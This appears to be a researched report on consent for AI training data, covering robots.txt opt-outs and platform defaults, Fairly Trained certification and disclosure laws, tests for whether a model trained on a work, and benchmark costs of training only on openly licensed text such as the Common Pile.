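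Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects web pages for millions of sites, introduced Content Signals in September 2025. A site owner adds a line to robots.txt with up to three uses set to yes or no: `search`, `ai-input` (feeding a page into a model to answer a question) and `ai-train`. A typical line is `Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no`. Leaving a use out neither grants nor refuses permission for it. Cloudflare (2025) announced that it would add this line to over 3.8 million domains whose owners had already switched on its ready-made robots.txt file. It left out `ai-input` because it did not know what the owners wanted and did not want to guess.

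Attempts to agree on one standard have gone badly. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains many of the internet's technical standards, set up a working group due to deliver a shared vocabulary by August 2025. Publishers wanted to be able to refuse AI summaries as well as training, and AI developers opposed this. By the end of the year the chairs had cut the draft to two categories, neither with settled support, according to Keller, one of the draft's editors. A "Do Not Train" registry run by the start-up Spawning disappeared when the company apparently closed in the summer of 2025.

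Courts can't write the common vocabulary that automatic compliance with opt-outs would need. In Kneschke v. LAION, a photographer's case against a non-profit that compiles image data sets, the appeal court in Hamburg required an opt-out that machines can act on in practice. Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* welcomes the clarification but observes that judges can only assess particular facts against past technology.

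### What a refusal can't reach

All of these signals are requests. Cloudflare warns customers in *robots.txt setting* that compliance is voluntary and that some crawler operators may ignore the file, and it sells separate tools that block crawlers from the page. Developers that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI have promised to follow robots.txt, but many crawlers belong to companies that have not signed it.

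Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, tested compliance by posting four versions of a robots.txt file in turn, from almost no restrictions to a complete ban for some bots, and recording which bots still visited. The bots obeyed some instructions but not others, though some of the apparent violations came from programs using another crawler's name. Earlier research reviewed by Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that the major AI companies' crawlers generally complied when they claimed to. In June 2024, however, journalists reported that the crawler of the AI search company Perplexity was ignoring robots.txt. The next month, 26 reputable news sites responded by using robots.txt to ban it completely.

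A refusal added today stops compliant crawlers from copying a site again, but it does not remove copies already in circulation. Longpre and colleagues give crawl dates for three widely used data sets: April 2019 for C4, up to February 2023 for RefinedWeb, and up to June 2023 for Dolma. OpenAI did not announce its training crawler, GPTBot, until August 2023, so site owners could not name it in a refusal while those crawls ran. Developers can voluntarily delete sites that have since objected, as the makers of Apertus did, and language models seem to perform almost as well without them.

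Robots.txt also covers only the site that posts it, so it doesn't protect copies of a work stored elsewhere. Bakos (2025), in *Metadata for rights reservation & beyond*, describes this problem for a working group of scientific publishers. A reader downloads an article from the publisher's site and stores it on another website, where a crawler collects it without encountering the publisher's opt-out. The group wants to put the rights reservation inside the file so that each copy includes it. That could help with PDFs of articles, but a paragraph pasted into a forum would lose the reservation.

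### Which sites opt out

Few sites refused AI crawlers before the middle of 2023. Longpre and colleagues used archived copies of robots.txt files to track 14,000 web domains from 2016 to April 2024. Over the last year of that period, the share of text in three AI training data sets that came from sites fully blocking at least one AI developer or web archive rose from about 1% to 5–7%. Among the largest sources, the share rose from under 3% to 20–33%, led by news sites. By April 2024, 26.5% of the 2,000 biggest sites had such a block, compared with 3.4% of a random sample.

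Many of these refusals applied to some companies' crawlers but not others'. Sites holding 25.9% of the text in the largest C4 sources barred OpenAI's crawlers, while sites holding 4.1% barred Meta's. Longpre and colleagues think it more likely that site owners didn't know about the lesser-known crawlers or couldn't keep their lists up to date than that they trusted Meta more. Sites' terms of service also conflicted with their robots.txt files. Terms of service restricted crawling for around 45% of the text in C4, about nine times the share that robots.txt restricted.

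The news sites that refuse AI crawlers are mostly reputable ones. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues compared 3,369 sites that the rating organisation Media Bias/Fact Check considers highly factual with 710 that it considers sources of misinformation. Among those with a robots.txt file in May 2025, 60.0% of the reputable sites asked at least one AI crawler to stay away completely, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. In September 2023, the figure for reputable sites was 23%. Popularity explains only part of the gap. The two groups have similar rates among the 10,000 or so most visited websites, but their rates diverge among less visited ones.

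The study gives some support to the worry that developers who respect opt-outs will train on more falsehoods, but it does not establish this, because the researchers did not examine any training set and developers filter what they collect. The researchers also sent requests under the name ClaudeBot to see which sites would block it regardless of their robots.txt rules. 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites did, a much smaller difference than the one between the two groups' robots.txt rules.

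### Who sets the signal

All of these figures are based on the assumption that a website's robots.txt file reflects its owner's decision. Lawenda (2026) tested this assumption in *Who sets the consent signal?*. In October 2026 he crawled every Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domain on lists drawn from Common Crawl, the non-profit web archive that supplies much of the world's AI training text, and reached 3,445,751 sites. He collected each site's opt-out signals. To work out who had written its robots.txt file, he compared the file with templates from website platforms and hosting companies and with other sites' files.

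Only 45,837 sites, or 1.3%, opted out. The rate ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Hardly any sites used TDMRep. Default settings on platforms and hosting services accounted for 78% of opt-outs in the Czech Republic, 71% in Slovakia and 15% to 20% in the other three countries.

Most of the Czech and Slovak total comes from one online shop platform, Shoptet. Its default template allows search engines but opts sites out of AI training. Without that template, the Czech rate would fall from 3.82% to 0.84% and the Slovak rate from 2.94% to 0.88%. Differences in platforms statistically account for 90% of the gap between the Czech Republic and Germany and 84% of the gap between Slovakia and Germany. The five countries also word their copyright laws differently, but five countries are too few to isolate the effect of the law.

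Whether a site opts out of AI training depends heavily on its platform's default. Among Polish shops on IdoSell, where the block is on unless the merchant turns it off, 95.2% carry it. About 60% of Czech Shoptet shops carry Shoptet's opt-out line. Where owners must turn on the opt-out themselves, at most 2.1% of sites using Cloudflare and 0.19% of those built with Squarespace have done so. Customers of these companies may differ in what they want, but surely not by that much. The timing at Shoptet also suggests that the company, rather than individual shopkeepers, added the line, because archived copies of 25 shops show it appearing on 23 of them within the same few weeks of August and September 2026.

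Lawenda calls this delegated consent, a signal that an intermediary sets on behalf of its users. He explains that his headline percentages probably overstate its extent. Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, so sites that block its crawler rarely appear in its archive or on lists made from it. To measure this effect, he randomly sampled 10,000 domains from the register of all Slovak domains, the only one of the five registers that is public.

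| Slovak sites | On the Common Crawl list | In the random sample |
|---|---|---|
| Opt out | 2.94% | 4.30% |
| Opt-outs set by a platform or hosting default | 71% | 30% |
| Opt-outs in a file unique to one site | 22% | 47% |

The list misses about a third of Slovak opt-outs, and most of those it misses are not platform defaults. In the better sample, defaults are therefore a large minority of refusals, not the great majority. But a site's owner didn't necessarily write a file that is unique to that site, since 43% of such files on the five lists appeared to be computer-generated. The study can't detect sites that block crawlers without posting a signal. Lawenda also didn't ask owners what they wanted, so some Shoptet merchants may be happy with the default.

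Sites on a widely used ranking of the most visited websites opted out between 3.6 and 13 times as often as other sites, and the rate was 31.3% among the 131 German sites in the global top 10,000. This fits the pattern Longpre and colleagues found in 2024. Large sites have staff who follow the subject, and they may also have more to lose.

A missing opt-out is therefore very poor evidence of consent. Nearly 99% of the sites on Lawenda's lists had posted none, and the uptake of optional settings suggests that most owners would have posted none whatever they thought. A posted refusal is better evidence, but it may reflect a platform's choice, and a list of blocked crawlers may omit companies the owner would also have refused. A developer that wrongly honours a refusal loses some text it could have used, whereas one that wrongly relies on silence uses someone's work against their wishes. Developers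 therefore have good reason to respect every opt-out they find, including defaults, but not to describe everything that remains as consented data.

Platforms could make the signals more informative by asking site owners whether to allow AI crawlers. Cloudflare has asked the owners of new domains since July 2025, which at least records a decision. But Keller points out that the person who runs the site, and so makes the decision, is often not the rights holder, and a photographer whose pictures appear on fifty websites would depend on all fifty owners to make the choice the photographer wants.

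## How a claim of permitted data is certified or checked

A customer can use an image generator for a year without learning where its training pictures came from. The model's parameters contain no record of the works used in training or their terms of use. Economists call such products credence goods, because buyers can't judge the quality they care about even after using them. Organic food is a common example, since a shopper can taste whether a tomato is ripe but needs a label to know how the farmer grew it.

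More AI companies now make claims that their customers can't verify. *Guilt-free AI?* (McEvoy, 2026) describes music companies filling their press releases with words such as "ethics" and "transparency". One of them is Suno, which previously admitted training its early models on music scraped without permission.

### Fairly Trained's certificate

Fairly Trained, the non-profit that Newton-Rex founded, certifies companies and individual models. Its *Licensed Model Certification* requires all training data to come from the sources that define a licensed-only model: contracts, open licences, the public domain and the developer's own material. Contracts must provide the material explicitly for training, open licences must suit the intended use, and public domain works must be in the public domain globally.

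The word "globally" makes the last condition stricter. Agatha Christie's *The Murder at the Vicarage* (1930), for example, came out of copyright in the United States in January 2026 but remains protected in Britain until the end of 2046. A developer that relies on fair use can't qualify, even if a court has ruled in its favour. Neither can one that scrapes the web and respects opt-outs, as Apertus's developers did, because a publisher that hasn't opted out hasn't granted a licence.

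Fairly Trained counts a licence from a record label or stock library as consent, whether or not the label or library asked its creators. It acknowledges that creators disagree about this and doesn't claim that its certificate settles the debate. At its launch, it planned to address the choice between opt-in and opt-out in later certifications.

The same requirements apply to any third-party model the company uses and to any model that generated synthetic data (training material made by AI). Otherwise, a developer could use a model trained on scraped novels to write a million stories, then train a second model on those stories and call them its own property.

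The company also needs a robust process for checking whether its suppliers hold the rights they are selling, and another for recording what went into each training run. It applies through a short online form, followed by a full written submission. Fairly Trained reviews the submission, may ask for more information, and re-evaluates the certificate every year. Its fees depend on the company's annual revenue:

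| Annual revenue | Submission fee | Annual fee | First-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $100,000 | $150 | $500 | $650 |
| Under $500,000 | $150 | $1,000 | $1,150 |
| Under $5 million | $250 | $2,000 | $2,250 |
| Under $10 million | $350 | $4,000 | $4,350 |
| Over $10 million | $500 | $6,000 | $6,500 |

The reviewers work from documents. Newton-Rex told Scientific American that the questions cover what the training data is and how the company makes sure its employees use nothing else. He called much of the process "trust-based" and said that Fairly Trained does not go into a company's systems. A reviewer could therefore notice that a developer has no contract for its music, but not that an engineer added scraped songs to an otherwise licensed data set.

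Newton-Rex thought this was adequate for the time being because companies that train without permission were "pretty open about it". His argument was fair in early 2024, when developers such as Stability AI were publicly defending fair use. It is weaker now that companies have started to advertise their ethics, because a company that wants to look responsible has more reason to hide what it scraped.

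Fairly Trained expects certified companies to report any later change that would disqualify them. If it learns of a problem some other way, it can withdraw the certificate without refunding the fee. It states no further penalty.

### Certifying one model inside a larger system

Many AI products combine several models with different training data. In a typical image generator, a text encoder turns the user's prompt into numbers, a second model called a U-Net uses those numbers to turn random noise into a compressed picture, and an autoencoder expands the result to full size.

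Small companies often use a text encoder that someone else trained. The first versions of Stable Diffusion used the one from CLIP, which OpenAI had trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet. A start-up could license every picture it used to train its own U-Net and still depend on scraped data to connect the words "Art Deco" with a particular look. The rule on third-party models would disqualify the whole product.

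The company could still apply to certify the U-Net alone. Fairly Trained already allowed this before August 2024, when it introduced a separate badge for such cases (*Updating our individual model certification*). It also began requiring companies to tell users which parts of a system are certified and which are not. The first two recipients of the badge were Jen, for its music generation models, and Kits AI, for its voice and instrument models.

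This is a reasonable compromise, because few start-ups could afford to train a good text encoder from scratch on permitted data. But buyers then have to read the disclosure and understand what the uncertified part does. An image generator couldn't follow a prompt without its text encoder.

### Who has been willing to apply

Fairly Trained announced 16 certified companies and models in 2024: nine in January, five in March and two in August. An undated list on its website includes 13 of them, so the current number is uncertain but appears to be small. Eleven of the 13 are music businesses. The other two are Voicemod, which makes voice-changing software, and KL3M, a family of language models for business use.

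OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic are absent. Newton-Rex said he had begun with small companies because they have less red tape. He also said that many of the largest developers couldn't meet the standard, and told Scientific American that he knew of no large language model that could. KL3M received its certificate soon afterwards, in March 2024.

Firefly is not certified by Fairly Trained, although Adobe advertises the model's training data as a reason to buy. Adobe relied on its existing agreement with Adobe Stock contributors, whereas Fairly Trained requires a contract that explicitly covers training. Adobe also trained Firefly partly on AI-generated pictures, including some from generators that would probably not qualify. The lack of certification doesn't prove that Firefly would fail, because a company with its own brand and legal department may see no need for an outside badge.

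### Laws that require disclosure

Certification is voluntary, but European Union law requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Under the European Commission's template, developers must list the main public data sets they used and the top 10% of web domains they scraped, ranked by how much content they took from each. Small companies can list fewer domains.

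A large newspaper can use such a summary to find out whether a developer scraped its site, but a photographer with a small website probably can't, since it is unlikely to be in the top 10%. The template requires even less detail about licensed material. A developer must state whether it has commercial licences with rights holders and what types of content they cover, but it need not name the sellers or describe the terms. The most informative part of a licensed-only model's summary would be a statement that the developer scraped nothing. Regulators could punish a developer for a false statement, but they don't check the training data work by work.

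California's A.B. 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers to post a high-level summary of their training data, including whether it contains copyrighted material and whether they bought or licensed it. Developers can comply without naming any specific book. *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, concludes that a copyright owner still has to sue to find out whether a particular work was used.

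Lawsuits can reveal how a company obtained its training data. According to the committee's account of Kadrey v. Meta, Meta tried to license books from publishers, found this harder than expected, and turned to pirate libraries with the approval of its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. A summary or certificate would not have revealed this. But few artists can afford to sue a company as rich as Meta to find out whether they have a case.

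A second Californian bill, A.B. 412, would have given copyright owners a cheaper way to ask whether a developer had used their works as training data. Under the June 30, 2026 text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 412*, an owner could have sent a developer the registration numbers of their works. The developer would have had 30 days to search its training data for exact or substantially similar copies and reply with a list of matches. Each further day of delay would have counted as a separate violation, with damages of $1,000 or the owner's actual loss, whichever was greater.

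The bill exempted models trained exclusively on copyrighted material that the developer had licensed "for the disclosed purpose" of training generative AI. This would have rewarded developers for buying permission and telling the seller why they wanted it. The bill also exempted models trained only on data sets that anyone can download for free, even if their compilers had scraped the contents. Its purpose was to let owners find their work, and they can search a public data set themselves.

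The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, opposed the bill, and Mullin (2026) argued on its behalf in *California’s AB 412 Still Demands Developers Do The Impossible* that developers could not realistically comply. He pointed out that the US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of registered works, and that software companies can register code without revealing it (republished in Techdirt's *ab 412*). He argued that large developers would hire lawyers and compliance staff, while hobbyists and small open-source projects would give up.

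The June 30 text deals with part of this objection, because the owner supplies the registration numbers and the developer searches only when someone asks. But owners need not provide a copy of the work in a form suitable for training, so for an unpublished program, a developer might have a registration number and nothing to compare with its own data. Mullin's point about small developers still applies, although a late amendment gave them 30 days after a warning to correct a violation, which makes the enormous penalties that industry groups predicted less likely.

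LegiScan's *CA AB412* records that a Senate committee held the bill back on August 13, 2026. The legislative session has since ended (WilmerHale, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*, 2026), so supporters would have to introduce a new bill. AB 412 would have covered only works registered with the Copyright Office and some older sound recordings, which excludes most web text and most photographs.

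### Provenance records and audits

Checking data can be hard even for an honest developer, who may be several sales removed from the person who collected it. To help with this, the Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies that includes IBM, Mastercard and Walmart, published provenance standards in 2024. Under these, a supplier attaches a standard set of facts to each data set, covering its source, history and permitted uses. These facts include the licence and where to find any documents recording consent.

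A record like this makes mistakes less likely. A developer can see that a collection of photographs is restricted to research before an engineer adds it to a commercial model's training data. But the supplier fills in the record, and a supplier willing to sell material it doesn't own would presumably also falsify the record.

Auditors can trace the data's history if the data is public. The Data Provenance Initiative, a research group that includes Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, did this for more than 1,800 text data sets before their study of AI restrictions in robots.txt files. The group compared the licences it found at the original sources with those on popular hosting sites. The sites listed no licence for more than 70% of the data sets, and more than half of the licences they did list were wrong.

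Those are very high error rates, and many of the developers who relied on the listings probably did so in good faith. The rates are also a reason to take Fairly Trained's due diligence requirement seriously, because a company that copied the licence from a hosting site could break the rules without knowing it. Outsiders can audit Comma's training text because anyone can download it, but they would need the owner's cooperation to do the same audit on data licensed by contract, such as a stock library's private sale to Bria.

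### Testing the model itself

Ideally, an outsider could test a finished model for a particular work without the developer's help. Researchers call this membership inference. Training makes a language model better at predicting the text it was trained on, so the tester runs the work through the model and calculates its average loss, a measure of how badly the model predicted each token:

loss = −(1/n) × the sum of log p(token | all earlier tokens)

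Here n is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A low loss suggests the model has seen the text before. It may also mean that the text is easy to predict, like a standard contract, or that other websites quote it at length.

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tried five versions of this test on models with public training data, so they could check the answers. In most settings, the tests barely beat random guessing. Large models are typically trained on each document only once or a few times, so each has little effect on the model, and unseen documents often share passages with those used in training. Some earlier tests had seemed much more accurate because their unseen texts were newer than the training texts, so the tests were partly detecting the date.

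Combining many documents works better. In *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024), Maini, Jia and colleagues added up weak signals from hundreds of texts at a time. They set a threshold at which a developer should be wrongly accused at most one time in ten, and their experiments produced no false accusations. The method requires similar texts that the developer certainly didn't use, such as an author's unpublished drafts, and access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't fully provide.

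Authors can also add made-up text to their work in advance, to help detect whether a model was trained on it. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues tested this in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024) by inserting made-up sequences into documents before training a small model. When a long sequence appeared 1,000 times, their test ranked it above an unused sequence about three times in four. That is well above chance but would be weak evidence in court, and a developer that removes duplicate text would delete most of the copies.

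False positives are a serious problem when genuine cases are rare. Suppose a developer has secretly used 50 works from a library of 10,000. A test that catches half of the used works and wrongly flags 1% of the others would produce about 125 accusations, 100 of them false. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that testers usually can't establish the false positive rate, because that would require an otherwise identical model trained without the work.

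The most convincing evidence that a model was trained on a text is its ability to reproduce a long passage word for word. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of the first Harry Potter novel, although most of the models they tested had not memorised most books. If a supposedly licensed-only model reproduced such a passage, that would be strong grounds for asking to see the licence. A failure to find one would mean little, especially since contracts like HarperCollins's require developers to prevent long quotations, and the filters that block them also hide evidence of memorisation.

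Developers could let outsiders check their claims without giving them unrestricted access. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers on how to get trustworthy evidence about AI systems in this way. The approaches they discussed included recomputation, in which a checker reruns part of a process to see whether it gives the stated result, and zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to prove a statement without disclosing the information behind it. Such methods could in principle confirm that a model was trained on a particular data set, but someone would still have to read the contracts to learn whether the developer had permission to use it.

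### When certification pays, and when lying pays

With checks this limited, it matters whether companies have a financial reason to be honest. An honest company should apply for a certificate if

R > F + C

where R is the extra annual revenue from being certified, F is the fee, and C is the annual cost of forgoing scraped data, including licence payments and any sales lost because the model is worse. For simplicity, this treats the extra revenue as pure profit.

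For a company with $20 million in annual revenue, an assumed 5% increase from certification would add $1 million. Self-Publishing Advice, a website for authors, says sellers can charge more for a certified product only if customers can afford the premium, want to do the right thing, and understand why the label represents it. The site doubts that the public understands copyright well enough to see why.

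The company's first-year fee is $6,500. Suppose it has to start buying licences and spends $2 million a year, the price of SourceAudio's $10 million catalogue spread over five years.

| Company | Extra revenue | Fee and data cost | First-year result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already uses only permitted data | $1,000,000 | $6,500 | Gains $993,500 |
| Would have to replace scraped data | $1,000,000 | $2,006,500 | Loses $1,006,500 |
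| Keeps scraping and lies | $1,000,000 | $6,500 | Gains $993,500, if nobody finds out |

The fee has almost no effect on the decision. A company that already uses only permitted data would break even if certification raised its revenue by 0.03%, while one that has to replace its data would need about 10%. This fits the list of certified companies fairly well. Rightsify is a music licensing business, and the virtual metal band Frostbite Orckings trained on its own team's material. For companies like these, C was probably close to zero before Fairly Trained existed. The certificate helps buyers find them, but there is little sign that it has persuaded a large developer to change how it gets data.

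The dishonest company earns exactly as much as the honest one that already has permission, and much more than one that would have to buy it. It is deterred only if

p × L > R − F

where p is the chance that someone catches it and L is what it then loses. With a gain of $993,500, the loss would have to exceed these amounts:

| Chance of detection | Loss needed to deter |
|---|---|
| 1% | $99.4 million |
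| 5% | $19.9 million |
| 25% | $4.0 million |
| 50% | $2.0 million |

Fairly Trained's penalty falls far short of this. A certified company has already paid the fee, so losing the certificate costs it only the future revenue the certificate would have brought. Deterrence has to come from elsewhere, such as customers who leave, regulators who punish deceptive advertising, or copyright owners who sue. At the Bartz settlement's rate of $3,109 per work, a claim over about 6,400 works would reach $19.9 million. But that settlement was about pirated copies, and if a court found the company's training to be fair use, it might be liable only for lying to customers.

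None of this is evidence that any certified company has lied. Small music companies depend on the goodwill of labels and musicians, and their founders may believe in what they are doing. But the certificate would be most valuable for a large developer with a lot to gain from a false claim, and a review of documents offers the least protection in that case.

Inspecting data sets would make false submissions more likely to be detected, but Fairly Trained's current fees wouldn't pay for many inspections. If all 16 companies and models announced in 2024 paid the top annual rate, it would collect $96,000 a year, probably less than the cost of one experienced engineer to do the inspections. A cheaper option would be to raise the penalty by making applicants sign a contract to pay a large sum if their submission turns out to be false. A start-up with little money could go bankrupt instead of paying,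 so this would work best on the large companies that have not applied.

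## What restricting the data costs language models

Training only on openly licensed text excludes nearly all of the web, while leaving out sites with opt-outs removes less than a tenth of a typical data set. Researchers have measured these two losses in separate experiments, with quite different results.

### Training on open licences alone

In 2023 Min, Gururangan and colleagues released SILO, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters trained only on public domain and permissively licensed text. It struggled with subjects that this text barely covered. The researchers partly made up for this by letting the model search a separate store of copyrighted books and news while producing an answer. An owner who objected could have a book deleted from the store, which isn't possible once a model has trained on it. But the design still raises the question of permission, for retrieval instead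 of training.

SILO's training set, the Open License Corpus, held 0.85 terabytes of text from 12 sources. The Common Pile, which Kandpal and colleagues published two years later, holds 7.6 terabytes from 30 sources, including research papers, software, patents, court decisions, old books and Wikipedia. Filtering removes duplicates, scanning errors, most non-English text and a lot of poor code, leaving 1.8 terabytes, 36% of which is patents. Openly licensed web pages contribute only 58 gigabytes, or about 14.5 billion tokens, roughly a thousandth of the 15 trillion that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas estimate for the public internet.

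To test how good this text is, Kandpal and colleagues trained a series of models with 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens each, varying only the data. They then gave every model the same seven multiple-choice tests, four of which appear in the table below. MMLU contains exam questions from 57 subjects, and ARC contains school science questions. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the sentence that best continues a description of an everyday activity, and in PIQA it chooses which of two ways of doing a practical task would work.

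| Training data | MMLU | ARC | HellaSwag | PIQA | Average of all seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb (scraped, carefully filtered) | 29.1 | 38.0 | 48.2 | 73.4 | 43.7 |
| OSCAR (scraped, lightly filtered) | 27.6 | 35.4 | 40.8 | 69.7 | 40.9 |
| Common Pile, filtered | 29.5 | 38.0 | 39.9 | 65.8 | 40.8 |
| The Pile (older mixture with unlicensed text) | 27.8 | 37.0 | 35.8 | 66.8 | 39.6 |
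| Common Corpus (open) | 27.0 | 34.2 | 33.6 | 61.0 | 37.6 |
| Open License Corpus (SILO's data) | 27.5 | 33.1 | 33.8 | 59.4 | 37.3 |
| KL3M (open) | 26.3 | 31.8 | 29.9 | 58.2 | 36.2 |

The Common Pile beat every other open collection and came 2.9 points behind FineWeb. That gap is larger than it looks, because random guessing would average about 29 points. Above that baseline, the Common Pile model scored about four fifths as many points as the FineWeb model, and the KL3M model about half as many. KL3M, which is mostly government documents, has the strictest licensing standard of the four open collections but is the weakest training text. Its models are currently the only language models on Fairly Trained's list.

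The Common Pile includes some material written as test questions, which might have given the model trained on it an unfair advantage. To check, Kandpal and colleagues trained another model without that material, and its average score was only slightly lower, at 40.0.

The losses are mostly in everyday knowledge. The Common Pile model matched the FineWeb model on ARC and MMLU, although at this size both were barely above guessing on MMLU. On HellaSwag and PIQA, it scored about eight points lower than the FineWeb model. Kandpal and colleagues cite earlier research showing that HellaSwag scores depend heavily on personal blogs, tutorials and writing about hobbies and sports. The Common Pile has little of this because people who write about their hobbies seldom add an open licence.

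Licensing contracts probably wouldn't replace the missing data, because nobody can sell a licence covering millions of hobby blogs. Forum posts are the closest substitute available to license.

### A second test, with a worse result

Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2025), in *open-sci-ref-0.02*, also compared models of 1.7 billion parameters, but trained them for longer, on 300 billion tokens each. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu, a selection of FineWeb's more educational pages, averaged 57% across 11 tests. The one trained on the Common Pile's filtered text averaged 50%, and the one trained on the English part of Common Corpus averaged 47%.

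The Common Pile's strength in science disappeared in this comparison. On the harder half of ARC, its model scored 36% and FineWeb-Edu's scored 48%. On the easier half, the scores were 63% and 77%. Part of the change comes from comparing it with FineWeb-Edu, since a data set chosen for educational value should do well on school science. But both open collections scored below every curated scraped set at each of the four model sizes. Nezhurina and colleagues' reference sets include the Pile, which the Common Pile had narrowly beaten in the shorter test.

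The longer test deserves more weight because it used ten times as much training text and the people who ran it had not built the Common Pile. They still had an interest in the result, however, since Nezhurina, Raj and several of their co-authors also helped to make MixtureVitae, a competing dataset of 211 billion tokens. It scored 56% in the same comparison, almost level with FineWeb-Edu.

In *MixtureVitae* (2025), Nguyen, May and colleagues present that result as proof that capable models don't need indiscriminate scraping. Their data set is not strictly open-licence, though. It includes government websites that the team used on a fair use argument, and transcripts from YouTube-Commons, which Kandpal and colleagues had rejected. A large share is also synthetic, including practice problems in mathematics and programming. The team generated this text only with models under permissive licences,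 but such a licence doesn't mean that the model's developer had permission to use its training text. Fairly Trained would ask about that training text, and Kandpal and colleagues avoided model-written material altogether.

The near-tie also depends on two of the 11 tests. MixtureVitae scored 39% on MMLU against FineWeb-Edu's 26%, and 49% against 21% on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning. Nezhurina and colleagues found both tests especially sensitive to training text that looks like instructions and answers. On the other nine, FineWeb-Edu led 64% to 59%. Practice questions can raise some scores substantially, but they have not made up for the missing web text on the other tests.

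### Comma and the models of 2023

Kandpal and colleagues then trained two larger models, Comma v0.1-1T and Comma v0.1-2T, each with 7 billion parameters, on 1 trillion and 2 trillion tokens respectively. The natural comparisons are the 7-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2, which were trained on the same amounts of text. The table also includes Qwen3 8B, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Alibaba that was trained on 36 trillion tokens. HumanEval and MBPP test whether a model can write short programs, and a problem counts as solved if any of the model's ten attempts works.

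| Test | Comma 1T | Llama 1 | Comma 2T | Llama 2 | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 42.4 | 34.8 | 49.8 | 45.8 | 77.0 |
| ARC, harder half | 52.8 | 44.5 | 45.8 | 48.5 | 57.2 |
| HumanEval (code) | 36.5 | 19.9 | 44.2 | 26.1 | 94.5 |
| MBPP (code) | 35.5 | 27.9 | 41.5 | 28.5 | 67.5 |
| HellaSwag | 62.6 | 76.2 | 64.4 | 76.2 | 77.0 |
| PIQA | 70.8 | 77.2 | 72.5 | 76.7 | 78.2 |
| Average of all 11 tests | 54.7 | 53.4 | 57.4 | 55.8 | 71.3 |
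| Average without code | 58.9 | 59.9 | 60.6 | 62.1 | 69.1 |

Both Comma models beat their Llama counterparts on average, but only because of their scores on the two programming tests. Without those tests, Llama 1 leads by 1.0 point and Llama 2 by 1.5. A developer who uses only openly licensed data gives up the least in code, because the free software movement has spent decades encouraging programmers to publish under open licences. A company that wants a coding assistant therefore has more reason to consider an open-licence model than a company that wants a general chatbot.

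Llama 1 and Llama 2 came out in 2023 and Comma in June 2025, so matching them meant catching up with models about two years old, at a time when progress was fast. Kandpal and colleagues had a good reason to compare Comma with these models, since a fair test of data needs models with similar training budgets. They warn that Qwen3's budget was far too large for a reliable comparison, but that doesn't give a customer choosing a model a reason to ignore Qwen3.

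The table also gives some idea of how much of the gap between Comma and Qwen3 is due to licensing. On HellaSwag, Llama 1 scored 76.2 after 1 trillion tokens and Qwen3 scored 77.0 after 36 trillion. More training text and two years of better methods added almost nothing, so Comma's deficit of about 13 points most likely comes from the kind of text it lacks. On MMLU, Llama 2 was also more than 30 points behind Qwen3 despite training on unlicensed data, so Comma's low score there is mostly due to its small training budget.

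### Too little text to catch up

A bigger budget would help Comma less than it helped Qwen3, because Comma would run out of new text. English text takes up about four bytes per token, so the filtered Common Pile contains

1,838 gigabytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 460 billion tokens

Kandpal and colleagues reached 1 trillion by repeating the better sources up to six times. They used only a quarter of the patents, whose language is unlike ordinary writing. To reach 2 trillion, they ran through the whole mixture twice. Some sources, such as open-access books, also appeared twice in each of the final "cool-down" phases, in which a model trains on selected high-quality text. The model therefore saw them 16 times:

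(6 main passes + 2 cool-down passes) × 2 = 16

Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge that repeating data has diminishing returns, and they think a mixture designed for 2 trillion tokens would have done better. The extra passes still helped, since Comma 2T scored 2.7 points higher than Comma 1T on average. But its score on the harder half of ARC fell by seven points, which might be due to chance or to the repetition. Matching Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens would take about 78 passes over all the data, including the patents.

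The small controlled test measured the quality of the text, but it could not have revealed the problem of shortage because it needed only 28 billion tokens, about 6% of the distinct text available.

The supply is growing. About half of the Common Pile dates from 2020 or later, which Kandpal and colleagues consider promising for future models. But if the filtered supply doubled every five years, it would not reach 36 trillion tokens until the mid-2050s. New licensing by a few large institutions or accepting more languages could speed this up considerably.

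Common Corpus takes the second route. It contains 2 trillion tokens in many languages, according to *Under the Influence* (2026), a study that used part of it. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2026) calls the data set the largest open one for training language models. It is about the same size as the unfiltered Common Pile but has much less English, which partly explains why models trained on it score lower on English tests. Its quality also varies, and *Under the Influence* discarded documents with too many stray characters before training, partly to avoid scanning errors.

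The shortage is worse for languages other than English. German Commons, by Gienapp and colleagues, contains 154 billion tokens. A developer training a German model on 1 trillion tokens would have to go through all of it between six and seven times, even if every document were good enough to use.

### The strongest open-licence model in late 2026

Comma v0.1-2T still appears to be the strongest language model trained only on openly licensed text, a year and a half after its release. The team behind Common Corpus has trained its own family, Pleias 1.0, whose largest model has 3 billion parameters, according to Willison (2024) in *New Pleias 1.0 LLMs trained exclusively on openly licensed data*. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) reports that TinyComma, a newer model with 1.8 billion parameters, beat other open models of about its size but not the 7-billion-parameter Comma models.

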